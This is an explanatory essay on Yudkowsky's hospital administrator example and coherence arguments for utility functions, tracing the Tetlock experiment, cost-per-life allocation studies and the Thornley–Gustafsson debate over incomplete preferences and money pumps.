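# The hospital administrator example in Yudkowsky's argument for utility functions

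## What is the hospital administrator example and where does it come from?

The hospital administrator example is a thought experiment about spending a fixed budget on saving lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, uses it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay he wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The essay is about why people who think about good decisions, or about very capable AI systems, keep using the idea of a "utility function". A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices favour outcomes with higher numbers. Yudkowsky thinks there are reasons beyond academic habit for using the idea, and the hospital is one of the examples he uses to show this.

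The administrator, Robert, has $100,000,000 and a long list of ways to spend it. A liver transplant for Johnny, who is five, costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. A new dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, or about $33,000 per life. Training the nurses to keep central lines (tubes that run into a large vein) clean costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, or $100 per life. Yudkowsky doesn't give the rest of the list, but the full list must cost more than $100,000,000, because otherwise Robert could fund everything and wouldn't have to choose.

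Now suppose Robert spends so well that nobody could move the money around and save more lives. Yudkowsky claims that an observer could then find a consistent price: a single figure in dollars per life, $500,000 say, such that Robert funded every option cheaper than that and refused every dearer one. If no single figure fits his choices, the same money could have saved more people. The easy case is a Robert who buys Johnny's liver and refuses to train the nurses. He has paid a million dollars for one life and turned down a hundred lives at $100 each, and no price explains both decisions. Had he swapped one for the other he would have saved 99 more people and had $990,000 left over. (Very large options complicate the claim, as Yudkowsky notes.)

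The argument relies on the assumptions that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, not about money, and that he counts every life equally. A dollar matters to him only because of what else it could have bought, so the price the argument puts on a life does not measure how much he treasures one. If his budget doubled, he would work further down the list to increasingly expensive options, and the price would rise without any change in his feelings. Yudkowsky supposes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, but does not claim that logic obliges him to.

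The price also describes Robert's behaviour, not his thoughts. He may find it repugnant to put a number on a life, and just keep adjusting the list until he can't see any way to save one more person. There may not even be a single price. If he takes every option below $500,000 per life and none above $600,000, and the list has no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

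### The experiment behind the example

Robert and Johnny come from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), a psychology paper about sacred values. A community treats these values as infinitely important, so that even comparing them with ordinary goods is an offence. Trading a sacred value for money is called a "taboo" trade-off, and trading one sacred value for another, such as one life for another, is called a "tragic" one. The researchers predicted that people would judge a decision maker more harshly the longer he pondered a taboo trade-off, even if he did the right thing in the end, but would think better of him for pondering a tragic one.

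They gave 228 participants a questionnaire about Robert, the director of health care management at a major hospital. The paper contains few details about the participants, except that the researchers made no special effort to find political extremists. Each participant read one of eight versions of the story. In four of them, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and salaries to attract talented doctors. In the other four, there was only one liver, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Participants then read either that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, or that he found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. Finally, they read what he chose.

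Participants rated on seven-point scales how bad, foolish, immoral or unfair the decision was, how much it disgusted them, and so on. They also said whether Robert should lose his job, whether he deserved punishment and whether they would end a friendship with him over the decision. Tetlock and colleagues combined these answers into an outrage score and a punishment score, each from 1 to 7. The average outrage scores were as follows.

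| | Johnny or the money (taboo) | Johnny or another boy (tragic) |
|---|---|---|
| Robert saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Robert chose the alternative | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Robert decided quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Robert decided after long thought | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Reactions to Robert hardly depended on which child he saved when he was choosing between two boys, but his choice mattered a great deal when he was weighing a boy against the hospital's other needs. As the researchers had predicted, long deliberation made him look better when he was choosing between children and worse when money was involved. The mildest reaction (1.51) came when he quickly chose Johnny over the money, and the harshest (5.71) when he agonised and then chose the hospital.

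The punishment scores followed a similar pattern but were lower, averaging 3.01 for taboo trade-offs and 2.67 for tragic ones. Participants who had read about a taboo trade-off were also more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation (4.88 against 4.06). The researchers call this "moral cleansing", a wish to reaffirm one's values after encountering a forbidden thought, but they acknowledge that the story may simply have persuaded people that hospitals needed more organs.

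Yudkowsky says most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question, which isn't quite what happened. Everyone in the taboo condition read that Robert faced that question, but when he saved Johnny, the average outrage was 2.45, well below the middle of the scale and lower than for either choice between the boys. People were upset mainly when he chose the hospital. The paper reports averages rather than how many subjects were outraged, so it has no figure to support "most", and none of the scales in this experiment mentioned anger by name.

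The summary does reflect a real finding, though. When Robert saved Johnny after long thought, participants' outrage at him scored about 3.4, more than double the score when he did so at once. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants found anyone who thinks that long about the dollar value of a child's life "morally suspect". A fairer summary would be that people condemned Robert for choosing the money and thought less of him for hesitating.

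None of this touches the claim about prices, which would be just as true or false if the participants had sent Robert flowers. A second difference between the paper and the essay is more interesting. The participants read nothing about lives that the equipment or the salaries would save. Yudkowsky supplies that part himself, with the reasonable remark that better hospital equipment presumably saves lives too. (In a footnote he sets the salaries aside, because a talented doctor whom one hospital hires is a doctor whom another hospital loses. He also ignores the fact that buying livers is illegal.)

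When the other spending saves lives, Robert is weighing lives against lives. By the paper's definitions, that looks more like a tragic trade-off, in which careful thought counted in his favour. No version of the 2000 questionnaire described the choice this way, so it is unknown how its readers would have judged the Robert of the essay.

### Earlier versions

Yudkowsky had used the experiment before, for a different purpose. In *True Rejection* (2011), his contribution to a Cato Unbound debate about libertarianism, the organ is a kidney and the child is six. He uses the example there to make a political point, that most people, liberal or conservative, want to punish an administrator who even thinks about the question, while libertarians don't. This combines two separate experiments from the 2000 paper. The comparison of political groups comes from the first, which had no hospital administrator.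 The researchers asked undergraduates from campus political organisations about deals such as buying and selling body parts, votes or adoption rights, and the twelve libertarians barely minded. The experiment with Robert did not compare political groups.

In his essay "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky also raises the worry that refusing to price lives might lead to deaths. He describes a team of researchers who worked out a project's cost per life saved and recommended it to a government agency as good value. The agency rejected the report because it held that nobody can put a dollar value on a human life, and then decided against the project. Yudkowsky had no citation to hand for the story, so it is best taken as an illustration. Readers quote the passage in an online discussion that links to McGraw and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-Offs, Relational Framing, and the Acceptability of Exchanges*.

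The hospital example had become an argument for utility functions by 5 May 2016, when Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford University on the difficulty of making advanced AI do what its makers intend. The budget was much smaller, at $1.2 million. The slides, Yudkowsky's *AI Alignment* (2016), list $1,000,000 for a sick child's liver transplant, $500,000 to maintain an MRI machine, $400,000 for an anaesthetic monitor and $200,000 for surgical tools. The tools cost $20,000 in the abridged transcript, also titled *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. On the slides' figures, the administrator can afford either the transplant and the tools or everything except the transplant. Neither version gives the number of lives each purchase would save, so readers can't calculate a price per life.

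Kolya, who heard the talk, complains in *A humane solution was never intended* that Yudkowsky gave no reference for the experiment and never said that the general hospital spending would save anyone. Yudkowsky therefore had little basis for accusing people who rushed to save the child of standing in the way of saving lives efficiently. This seems a fair complaint about the talk. A commenter on the post replied that the question includes no figure for the lives saved by hospital upkeep, and nobody knows the exact number, but that this is no reason to assume it is zero. The 2017 essay names the paper and gives a number of lives for each option.

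Yudkowsky also makes the step to AI most plainly in the talk. He told his audience that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics were not even worth considering as a design, because they are not a utility function. He then gave three examples: a traveller who wastes money going in circles between three cities, the hospital, and a puzzle about gambles. From these he concluded that once agents are advanced enough to have lost most of their visibly self-defeating habits, they "will behave as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions". He offered this as the reason for discussing future AI in terms of utility functions rather than particular training methods. Whether the examples support that conclusion is disputed.

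### The example's place in the essay

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* follows the same order as the talk but uses pizza instead of cities. Its example is a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before the slice arrives, somebody offers to change it to onion for free, and then to mushroom, also for free. The person prefers each new slice to the one before, so they accept every swap and end up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. A series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards is called a money pump.

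The pizza eater has followed a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The alternative here was to keep the first slice and the penny. This person also can't be given a utility function, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would fix the problem, and the argument doesn't establish which ranking is correct.

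The pizza example establishes only a ranking of preferences. The hospital example adds amounts, because Robert must decide how much of one thing to give up for another. If his spending doesn't fit any single price per life, he has followed a dominated strategy, like the pizza eater, because he could have saved more lives with the same money. If he values all lives equally, his utility function is just the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky then lets him value a child's life at, say, five times an elderly person's. Robert now needs consistent exchange rates between different kinds of lives, which serve as his utilities. Without them, he will end up saving fewer people of one kind and no more of any other.

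After the hospital example, Yudkowsky introduces uncertainty. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Robert counts lives equally, an option with an even chance of saving ten people or nobody has an expected utility of five lives. The hospital list already includes such an average, the "expected" 100 lives from training the nurses, before Yudkowsky has given any reason for averaging. His later examples, on betting and the Allais paradox, are meant to give that reason. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which most people's answers fit no utility function.

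Together these steps form a coherence argument, meaning an argument that an agent will follow a dominated strategy unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley writes that people who work on AI safety have discussed such arguments for about fifteen years, and often say that mathematical theorems support them. Thornley denies that such theorems exist. Yudkowsky believes they do, but in a footnote he describes his own examples, including the hospital, as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and grants that no real mathematician would call any of them a proof.

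## When does inconsistent spending cost lives?

Yudkowsky's claim about prices has a short proof if Robert can divide his options. The proof works by exchanging one purchase for another, like swapping Johnny's liver for the nurses' training. If Robert gives up the liver and buys both the training and the dialysis machine, he saves 102 more people and has $890,000 left.

If no single price per life separates what Robert funded from what he refused, he must have funded something that costs more per life than something he turned down. Otherwise, any price between the two groups would separate them. Suppose the more expensive option costs $600,000 per life and the cheaper one $400,000. Moving $1,200,000 from the first to the second gives up two lives and saves three. The same reasoning applies to other figures, because a dollar saves more lives where the cost per life is lower. So if no reallocation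 of Robert's money would save more lives, he has funded everything below some cost per life and nothing above it.

Economists have used this rule for decades. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, apply it to a government agency with a fixed budget. The agency divides each project's benefit by its cost, then funds projects from the highest ratio down until the money runs out. The ratio at that point is the cut-off. It is the inverse of Robert's price, so a cut-off of one life per $500,000 is a price of $500,000 per life. Their example has a budget of 70 and five possible projects.

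| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |

The agency funds projects 4 and 3 in full and spends the remaining 20 on two-thirds of project 2, for a total benefit of 180. The cut-off is 2.0, and one more unit of budget would buy two more units of benefit. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the budget.

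Here the money runs out partway through a project, so only one cut-off fits. With a budget of 80, the agency could have finished project 2 and stopped, and any cut-off between 1.0 and 2.0 would have fit its choices equally well. This is why a range of prices can fit Robert's spending when his list has a gap. Such gaps seem common in practice. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 life-saving programmes and found that the cost per life varied enormously. Within a broad range, the dollar value they put on a life usually made no difference to which policies looked worthwhile.

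### Options that can't be divided

Inconsistent spending doesn't always reduce the number of lives saved when options can't be bought in part, as with Johnny's liver. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three options. Option A costs $6 million and saves seven lives, while B and C cost $5 million each and save five lives each. He can't afford A together with either of the others, so he saves the most people, ten, by buying B and C. But A costs about $857,000 per life, and B and C cost $1 million per life. Any price per life high enough to justify B and C also justifies A, which he refused. No consistent price fits his choices, even though he couldn't have saved more people with the money.

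The same thing happens to the agency in Weinstein and Zeckhauser's example if it must fund each project in full or not at all. The highest benefit it can then achieve is 160, and neither of the two plans that achieve it fits a cut-off. One plan funds projects 1, 3 and 4 but leaves out project 2, which is twice as good value as project 1. The other funds projects 2 and 3 but leaves out project 4, the best value on the list.

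Yudkowsky anticipates part of this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Robert might have to pass up an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200,000,000 because he has only $100,000,000. Yudkowsky therefore limits the claim to options that are "small enough or granular enough". A $6 million option isn't small next to a $10 million budget, so the claim doesn't apply to the counterexample.

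Yudkowsky's other caveat is less successful. It covers a case where Robert has $4 million left, can't afford to save 15 lives for $5 million, and instead saves eight lives for $4 million. Yudkowsky says Robert still acts like someone with a consistent price who buys all the best options he can afford. But someone who followed that policy with A, B and C would buy A, leave the remaining $4 million unspent, and save three fewer people than Robert could.

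How much this matters depends on the size of the options relative to the budget. Suppose Robert has his full $100,000,000 and funds options in order of cost per life saved, lowest first, until he reaches one he can't afford. If that option costs $1,000,000 and would save two lives, he has less than $1,000,000 left and has already saved more than 198 people. No other way of spending the budget could save as many as two more. The cut-off rule is therefore almost exactly right for a big hospital with many small options, but it can save far fewer lives than the best choice would when a small hospital is choosing between a few expensive projects.

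Hospitals also run short of things other than money. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* (2024) considers a set of choices for Britain's National Health Service, including who should get hip and knee replacements, when both money and operating-theatre time are limited. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health. Funding everything below £20,000 per QALY would have exceeded the limits by £35.7 million and 30,000 theatre hours. Lowering the threshold to £15,000 would have kept spending within budget but still required too many theatre hours.

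When the NHS had to adopt each intervention in full or not at all, the feasible combination with the most QALYs left out three interventions that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and included two that cost more. Even if the NHS could adopt interventions in part, a single price would not be enough, because each scarce resource needs its own price. Robert would need one price in dollars and another in hours of surgery.

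### Children, old people and fruit

Yudkowsky then drops the assumption that all lives count equally. If Robert would move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children, he can't be trying to save as many lives as possible, so the fact that he saves fewer people no longer proves he wasted money. Yudkowsky replaces the people with fruit to make the problem less distracting. Alice has some apples and oranges and makes three trades.

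| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving eight apples for two oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving one orange for two apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving one orange for three apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice bought two oranges at four apples each, then sold one for two apples and another for three. She ended up with one orange, as before, and three fewer apples, so she would have done better not to trade. Her trades don't fit any fixed value for an orange, because buying made sense only if an orange was worth at least four apples to her, and selling for two made sense only if it was worth no more than two.

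Yudkowsky's argument assumes that she prefers more fruit to less, and he says so. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that if an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, her holdings are worth −23, −21, −18 and −17 in turn, so every trade is an improvement.

Yudkowsky concludes that Robert, likewise, will follow a dominated strategy unless he trades young lives for old at a fixed rate. But Alice's trades are a counterexample. Suppose she could make only the first two trades, and made both. She has two apples and two oranges, and her trades still imply contradictory values for an orange. If she had made neither trade, only the first, or only the second, she would have had eight apples and one orange, three oranges and no apples, or ten apples and no oranges. Each would have left her with less of one fruit, so her strategy isn't dominated. If she could have made half of the first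 trade, four apples for one orange, and skipped the second, she would have had four apples and two oranges, which is better.

In a hospital version, Robert's budget will buy any one of three packages, which save ten children, ten old people, or four of each. If he picks four of each, he hasn't followed a dominated strategy, because either alternative would save fewer people from one of the groups. But no fixed values per life make this package the best. If a child's life is worth *c* and an old person's *o*, the mixed package is worth 4*c* + 4*o*. That is at most eight times the larger value, and one of the other packages is worth ten times the larger value.

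Mathematicians who study decisions with several goals know this problem well. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard term for a result like four of each, "unsupported", which means that no other option dominates it but no weighted sum of the goals makes it the best. The same problem arises in engineering, where a designer might have to trade a bridge's weight against its rigidity.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) gives a condition under which every undominated result is the best for some fixed weights, although some of the weights may be zero. Roughly, the condition is that the designer can also achieve any blend of two achievable results. Without it, there may be undominated results that are not the best for any weights.

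Robert would meet the condition if he could split his budget. Half the money would save five children and the other half five old people, and saving five of each dominates saving four of each. Every split saves ten people in total, so if he values the two groups equally, five of each is as good as any other split. Yudkowsky's claim about two kinds of life therefore holds under much the same condition as his claim about one kind, namely that the options can be divided.

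Even when Robert can't split the budget, his choice may still fit a utility function. Suppose his utility is the square root of the number of children he saves plus the square root of the number of old people he saves. Each additional person saved from a group then adds a little less than the one before. Saving ten people from one group gives him a utility of about 3.16, and saving four from each gives him 2 + 2 = 4, so he prefers to save four from each. An administrator who hated to abandon either group completely might well choose this way. The rate at which he would trade children for old people changes with how many of each he has already saved, so a utility function doesn't require the fixed exchange rates that Yudkowsky uses.

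### How many lives does real spending waste?

The best-known estimate is about 60,000 lives lost a year in the United States. It comes from *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), by Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. They drew on *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995), which surveyed 587 ways to prevent early deaths. For the 185 with national figures on costs and years of life saved, Tengs and Graham asked experts how fully the country had already adopted each one.

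Tengs explains the method in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. Screening all black newborns for sickle cell disease, for example, would cost $226,876 a year. Hospitals screened about 80% of them, so the study counted about $181,500 as current spending.

By this reckoning the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Tengs and Graham then applied the cut-off rule, moving the same money to whatever saved a year of life most cheaply. This would have saved about 1,230,000 years, with a cut-off of about $600,000 per year of life. They put the difference at 60,200 lives annually. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. (This is more than the $21.4 billion it was spending, presumably because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking,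 save more money than they cost.)

The existing spending averaged only about $36,000 per year of life, but costs varied widely between programs. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life, while sickle cell screening cost $236. Moving $45,000 from the plants to screening would have covered the remaining newborns and added 192 years of life. By the same figures, the people near the emissions would have lost about three days of life in total. Indivisibility is not much of an obstacle here, because a health system can usually extend screening or treatment to a few more patients at a time.

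In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticizes the estimate because much of the money that Tengs and Graham proposed to move may never have been spent. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only eleven of these into effect, leaving 79 that it had not. Tengs, however, told a Senate committee that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. The study must therefore have assumed that somebody was already paying for at least 59 controls that the EPA never imposed.

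Tengs replied that, according to the experts, firms might implement the controls to some extent even without a rule. Heinzerling finds it hard to believe that firms would volunteer for such expensive controls. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the study doesn't give its assumption for each measure.

Another problem is that the list includes some measures several times, with different analysts' estimates. The phosphorus plants appear five times. Tengs and Graham counted only years of life, although pollution controls also prevent nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems. They reduced future benefits by 5% for each year of delay, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This makes cancer prevention look expensive, because most of its benefits arrive decades later.

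Heinzerling also objects to how Graham used the number. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder" and cited the research in arguing for changes to federal regulation. But more than half of the potential gain was in medicine, and less than 2% could have come from reallocating resources within the EPA. Tengs denied that the research was about the EPA. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008), Graham defends weighing costs against benefits more generally, and says that this also helped to protect and advance life-saving rules while he was at the White House.

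After these criticisms, the figure of 60,000 looks unreliable and probably too high, but the inconsistency itself is harder to dismiss. American surgeons were performing heart transplants at about $158,000 per year of life, while a fifth of black newborns missed a test that cost $236 per year of life. Taking the $45,000 from transplants instead of phosphorus plants would have given up three to four months of life to gain the same 192 years. Still, no single administrator like Robert controlled all this money. A hospital can't spend a factory's budget for filters, so the total doesn't measure the waste of any one decision maker.

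The NHS in England is a closer match for Robert, because it can choose between new drugs and its existing services. *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* (London School of Economics, 2024) describes a study of that choice. Between 2000 and 2020, new drugs added an estimated 3.75 million years of full health and cost £75 billion. Spending the same money on existing services could have added 5 million years. That works out at £20,000 per year of full health for the drugs and £15,000 for the services.

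LSE attributes the loss to the £20,000 to £30,000 threshold that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used when assessing new medicines for the NHS. NICE has since raised it. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports the drug industry's estimate of how many people will gain. Unless the NHS gets extra money to pay for the drugs, a full count would also have to subtract the health other patients lose.

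## Must an agent that avoids waste have a utility function?

The hospital example gives Robert at most relative values, such as valuing one child's life as much as five old people's lives. It doesn't settle how he should weigh a guaranteed rescue against a gamble, so *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* goes on to discuss bets.

One of its arguments is that the weights people put on possible outcomes must add up to 1. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. You offer them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples by their weights, so they accept it and are certain to lose 0.2 apples.

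This assumes that people multiply values by weights at all. Yudkowsky uses this version of the Allais paradox to suggest why they should.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1,000,000 for certain | 90% chance of $5,000,000 |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1,000,000 | 45% chance of $5,000,000 |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. No utility function fits both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first answer means that $1,000,000 has more utility than 0.9 times the utility of $5,000,000. The second means that half the utility of $1,000,000 is less than 0.45 times the utility of $5,000,000. Doubling both sides gives the opposite of the first answer.

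Yudkowsky then tries to show that this pattern costs money. A switch starts at A, and in one minute somebody will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the player gets whichever option of the first choice the switch points to. Before the toss, this amounts to the second choice, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player now faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Leaving the switch alone would have saved two cents.

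The trick doesn't work on players who look ahead. If they know they will switch back after tails, they have no reason to pay the first penny. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses this kind of objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and constructs more elaborate money pumps that work on agents with foresight. Yudkowsky doesn't construct such pumps. He says the real argument for expected utility is the complete class theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, but admits he doesn't know how to turn it into a simple demonstration. Since the essay's own examples aren't proofs, its case for utility functions depends largely on what the theorems establish.

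### What the theorems assume

The best-known theorem about expected utility is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Elliott Thornley sets it out in *There are no coherence theorems*, published in February 2023. An agent's preferences match the expected values of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

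- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same. (The usual answers to the Allais paradox violate this.)
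- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent that violates one of the theorem's axioms has no utility function of the right kind. The theorem doesn't cover dominated strategies, so we need a further argument to show that such an agent will waste anything.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern are the wrong target, because the essay never mentions them. The complete class theorem is closer to what Yudkowsky needs, because it does concern dominated strategies. As Thornley states it, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that assigns every possible circumstance a probability above zero.

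For example, suppose Robert must order one vaccine before he knows which of two strains of flu will arrive. One vaccine saves ten people if the first strain comes and nobody if the second does. Another does the reverse, and a general vaccine saves six people either way. Ordering the general vaccine isn't a dominated strategy, and it is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of the first strain between 40% and 60%.

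If the general vaccine saved only four people, it would not be the best choice however likely each strain was. But then it would be dominated, because Robert could toss a coin to choose between the other two vaccines and expect to save five people whichever strain came.

The example works because Robert measures every outcome in lives, so he can already compare them all. Thornley objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes this. It applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without complete preferences will waste anything. Thornley argues that the other results people call coherence theorems don't show this either, because some have the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and others concern only an agent's beliefs.

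Doubts about completeness are much older than this debate. The game theorist Robert Aumann called the completeness axiom "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory, in a passage that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes.

### Robert with a preferential gap

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to choose something, because it can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide if a dollar is added to the egg. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after one option is slightly improved.

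Thornley doesn't discuss Robert, but the argument is easy to adapt. Suppose Robert prefers saving two children to saving one, but has no preference between saving eight old people and either of those options. No utility function fits these preferences, because saving eight old people would need the same utility as saving two children and the same utility as saving one child, but saving two children needs a higher utility than saving one.

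A set of utility functions can describe Robert, though, which is how *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* treats incomplete preferences in general. Suppose the functions in the set value one child as much as anywhere from two to ten old people, and Robert prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Two children are then worth between four and 20 old people. Eight old people fall within both ranges, so he has no preference between saving them and saving either one child or two.

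Now suppose Robert is about to save two children, and somebody offers to let him save eight old people instead. He has no preference, so he might accept. Then somebody offers to let him save one child instead of the eight old people. He has no preference here either, so he might accept again. Accepting both offers is a dominated strategy, because he saves one child when he could have saved two.

Thornley points out that Robert's preferences never force him into this. He can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. Having turned down two children, he refuses to swap the eight old people for one child. He avoids the loss without deciding how many old people a child is worth, and he was free to go either way in the first choice.

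The policy never requires him to act against his preferences either, provided that:

- his strict preferences are transitive,
- he knows in advance which trades people will offer him, and
- he can predict his own later choices and take them into account.

The policy could cause trouble only if it ruled out an option and left Robert with something he liked even less. But if the ruled-out option is worse than something he turned down earlier, the remaining option is too, by transitivity. Robert would have seen that everything ahead was worse than that earlier option, and would not have turned it down. If he lacks the foresight to see this, Thornley says, any loss may be due to his knowledge or reasoning and not his preferences. The policy also requires him to remember what he has turned down.

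A commenter called Shiney asks whether the policy just completes Robert's preferences. After he has turned down two children, Robert acts as though he preferred eight old people to one child. Thornley agrees that this can happen, but only after an agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen.

Thornley also describes a way to detect a gap from someone's choices. Suppose Robert chooses two children over eight old people, then accepts a swap to the eight old people, and then refuses a swap to three children. The first two choices suggest that he has no preference between two children and eight old people. If he were exactly indifferent, he would take the three children. The test assumes that Robert doesn't anticipate later offers. Somebody who preferred eight old people to three children could make the same choices if they knew that the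 first swap was coming.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a small-improvement argument. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when such an argument reveals incomplete preferences. They conclude that the argument need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

### Replies to Thornley

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Thornley had drawn the line between theorems and arguments in the wrong place. Every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y", so having premises is no objection to these ones. Shah also offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said didn't exist. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and never pays more than it receives over a circular series of switches. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then somebody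 must pay it to go from the third back to the first.

Thornley accepts that this is a theorem, but it rules out only circular preferences, like those of the pizza eater, and doesn't produce a utility function without further assumptions. It also assumes completeness, as Shah acknowledges, because the agent has a price for every switch.

After some discussion, Shah and Thornley agreed that an agent with complete, transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must look like an expected-utility maximizer. Shah still finds Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem "pretty weird", and says that people had already criticised the failure to state the completeness assumption. The dispute is largely about wording, but the assumption matters because Robert's preferences are incomplete.

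Another commenter, Habryka, thinks completeness is a reasonable assumption and challenges Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system that would violate it. NunoSempere suggests that working out a preference between every pair of options might take too many resources, or that a system might learn incomplete preferences by imitating people. But the usual training data may not show such preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises current methods of aligning AI with human values because they generally make people pick one of two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

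Gustafsson offers a more direct challenge, a money pump argument for completeness. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. Once Robert has swapped the two children for eight old people, he can no longer save the two children, so they give him no reason to refuse the swap to one child. Yet the two swaps together are irrational. Gustafsson holds that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. Since the second swap is not irrational, the first must be, and Robert should have kept the two children. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a money pump in which an agent with incomplete preferences is compelled to make each choice that leads to the loss.

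Thornley's policy breaks the principle because it makes Robert's choice depend on an option he no longer has. In the comments, Gustafsson calls the policy a form of "resolute choice" (sticking to a plan for its own sake), which the book argues against. He adds that Robert could avoid the loss equally well by completing his preferences, so avoiding the loss can't be a reason to prefer the policy.

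Thornley answers that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction about what AIs will do. Even if Robert had no good reason to refuse the last swap, an AI might refuse it. Many people take the past into account when they choose, and an AI could have a better memory than they do.

Thornley seems right about prediction. An AI that follows the policy loses nothing by its own standards, whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. This shows that such an AI is possible, but gives little reason to expect developers to build one. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) cites a version of the policy as evidence that an agent can avoid exploitation without having preferences about everything.

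If Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, his other arguments are weakened too. Thornley notes that the money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. For continuity, Gustafsson claims to have only "almost" a money pump.

### Markets and committees

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, had already argued that a system can be efficient without acting like a single utility maximizer. His example is an idealized market, in which nobody can gain from a further trade without making someone else worse off. The market as a whole may still have no utility function, because its behaviour depends on who owns what.

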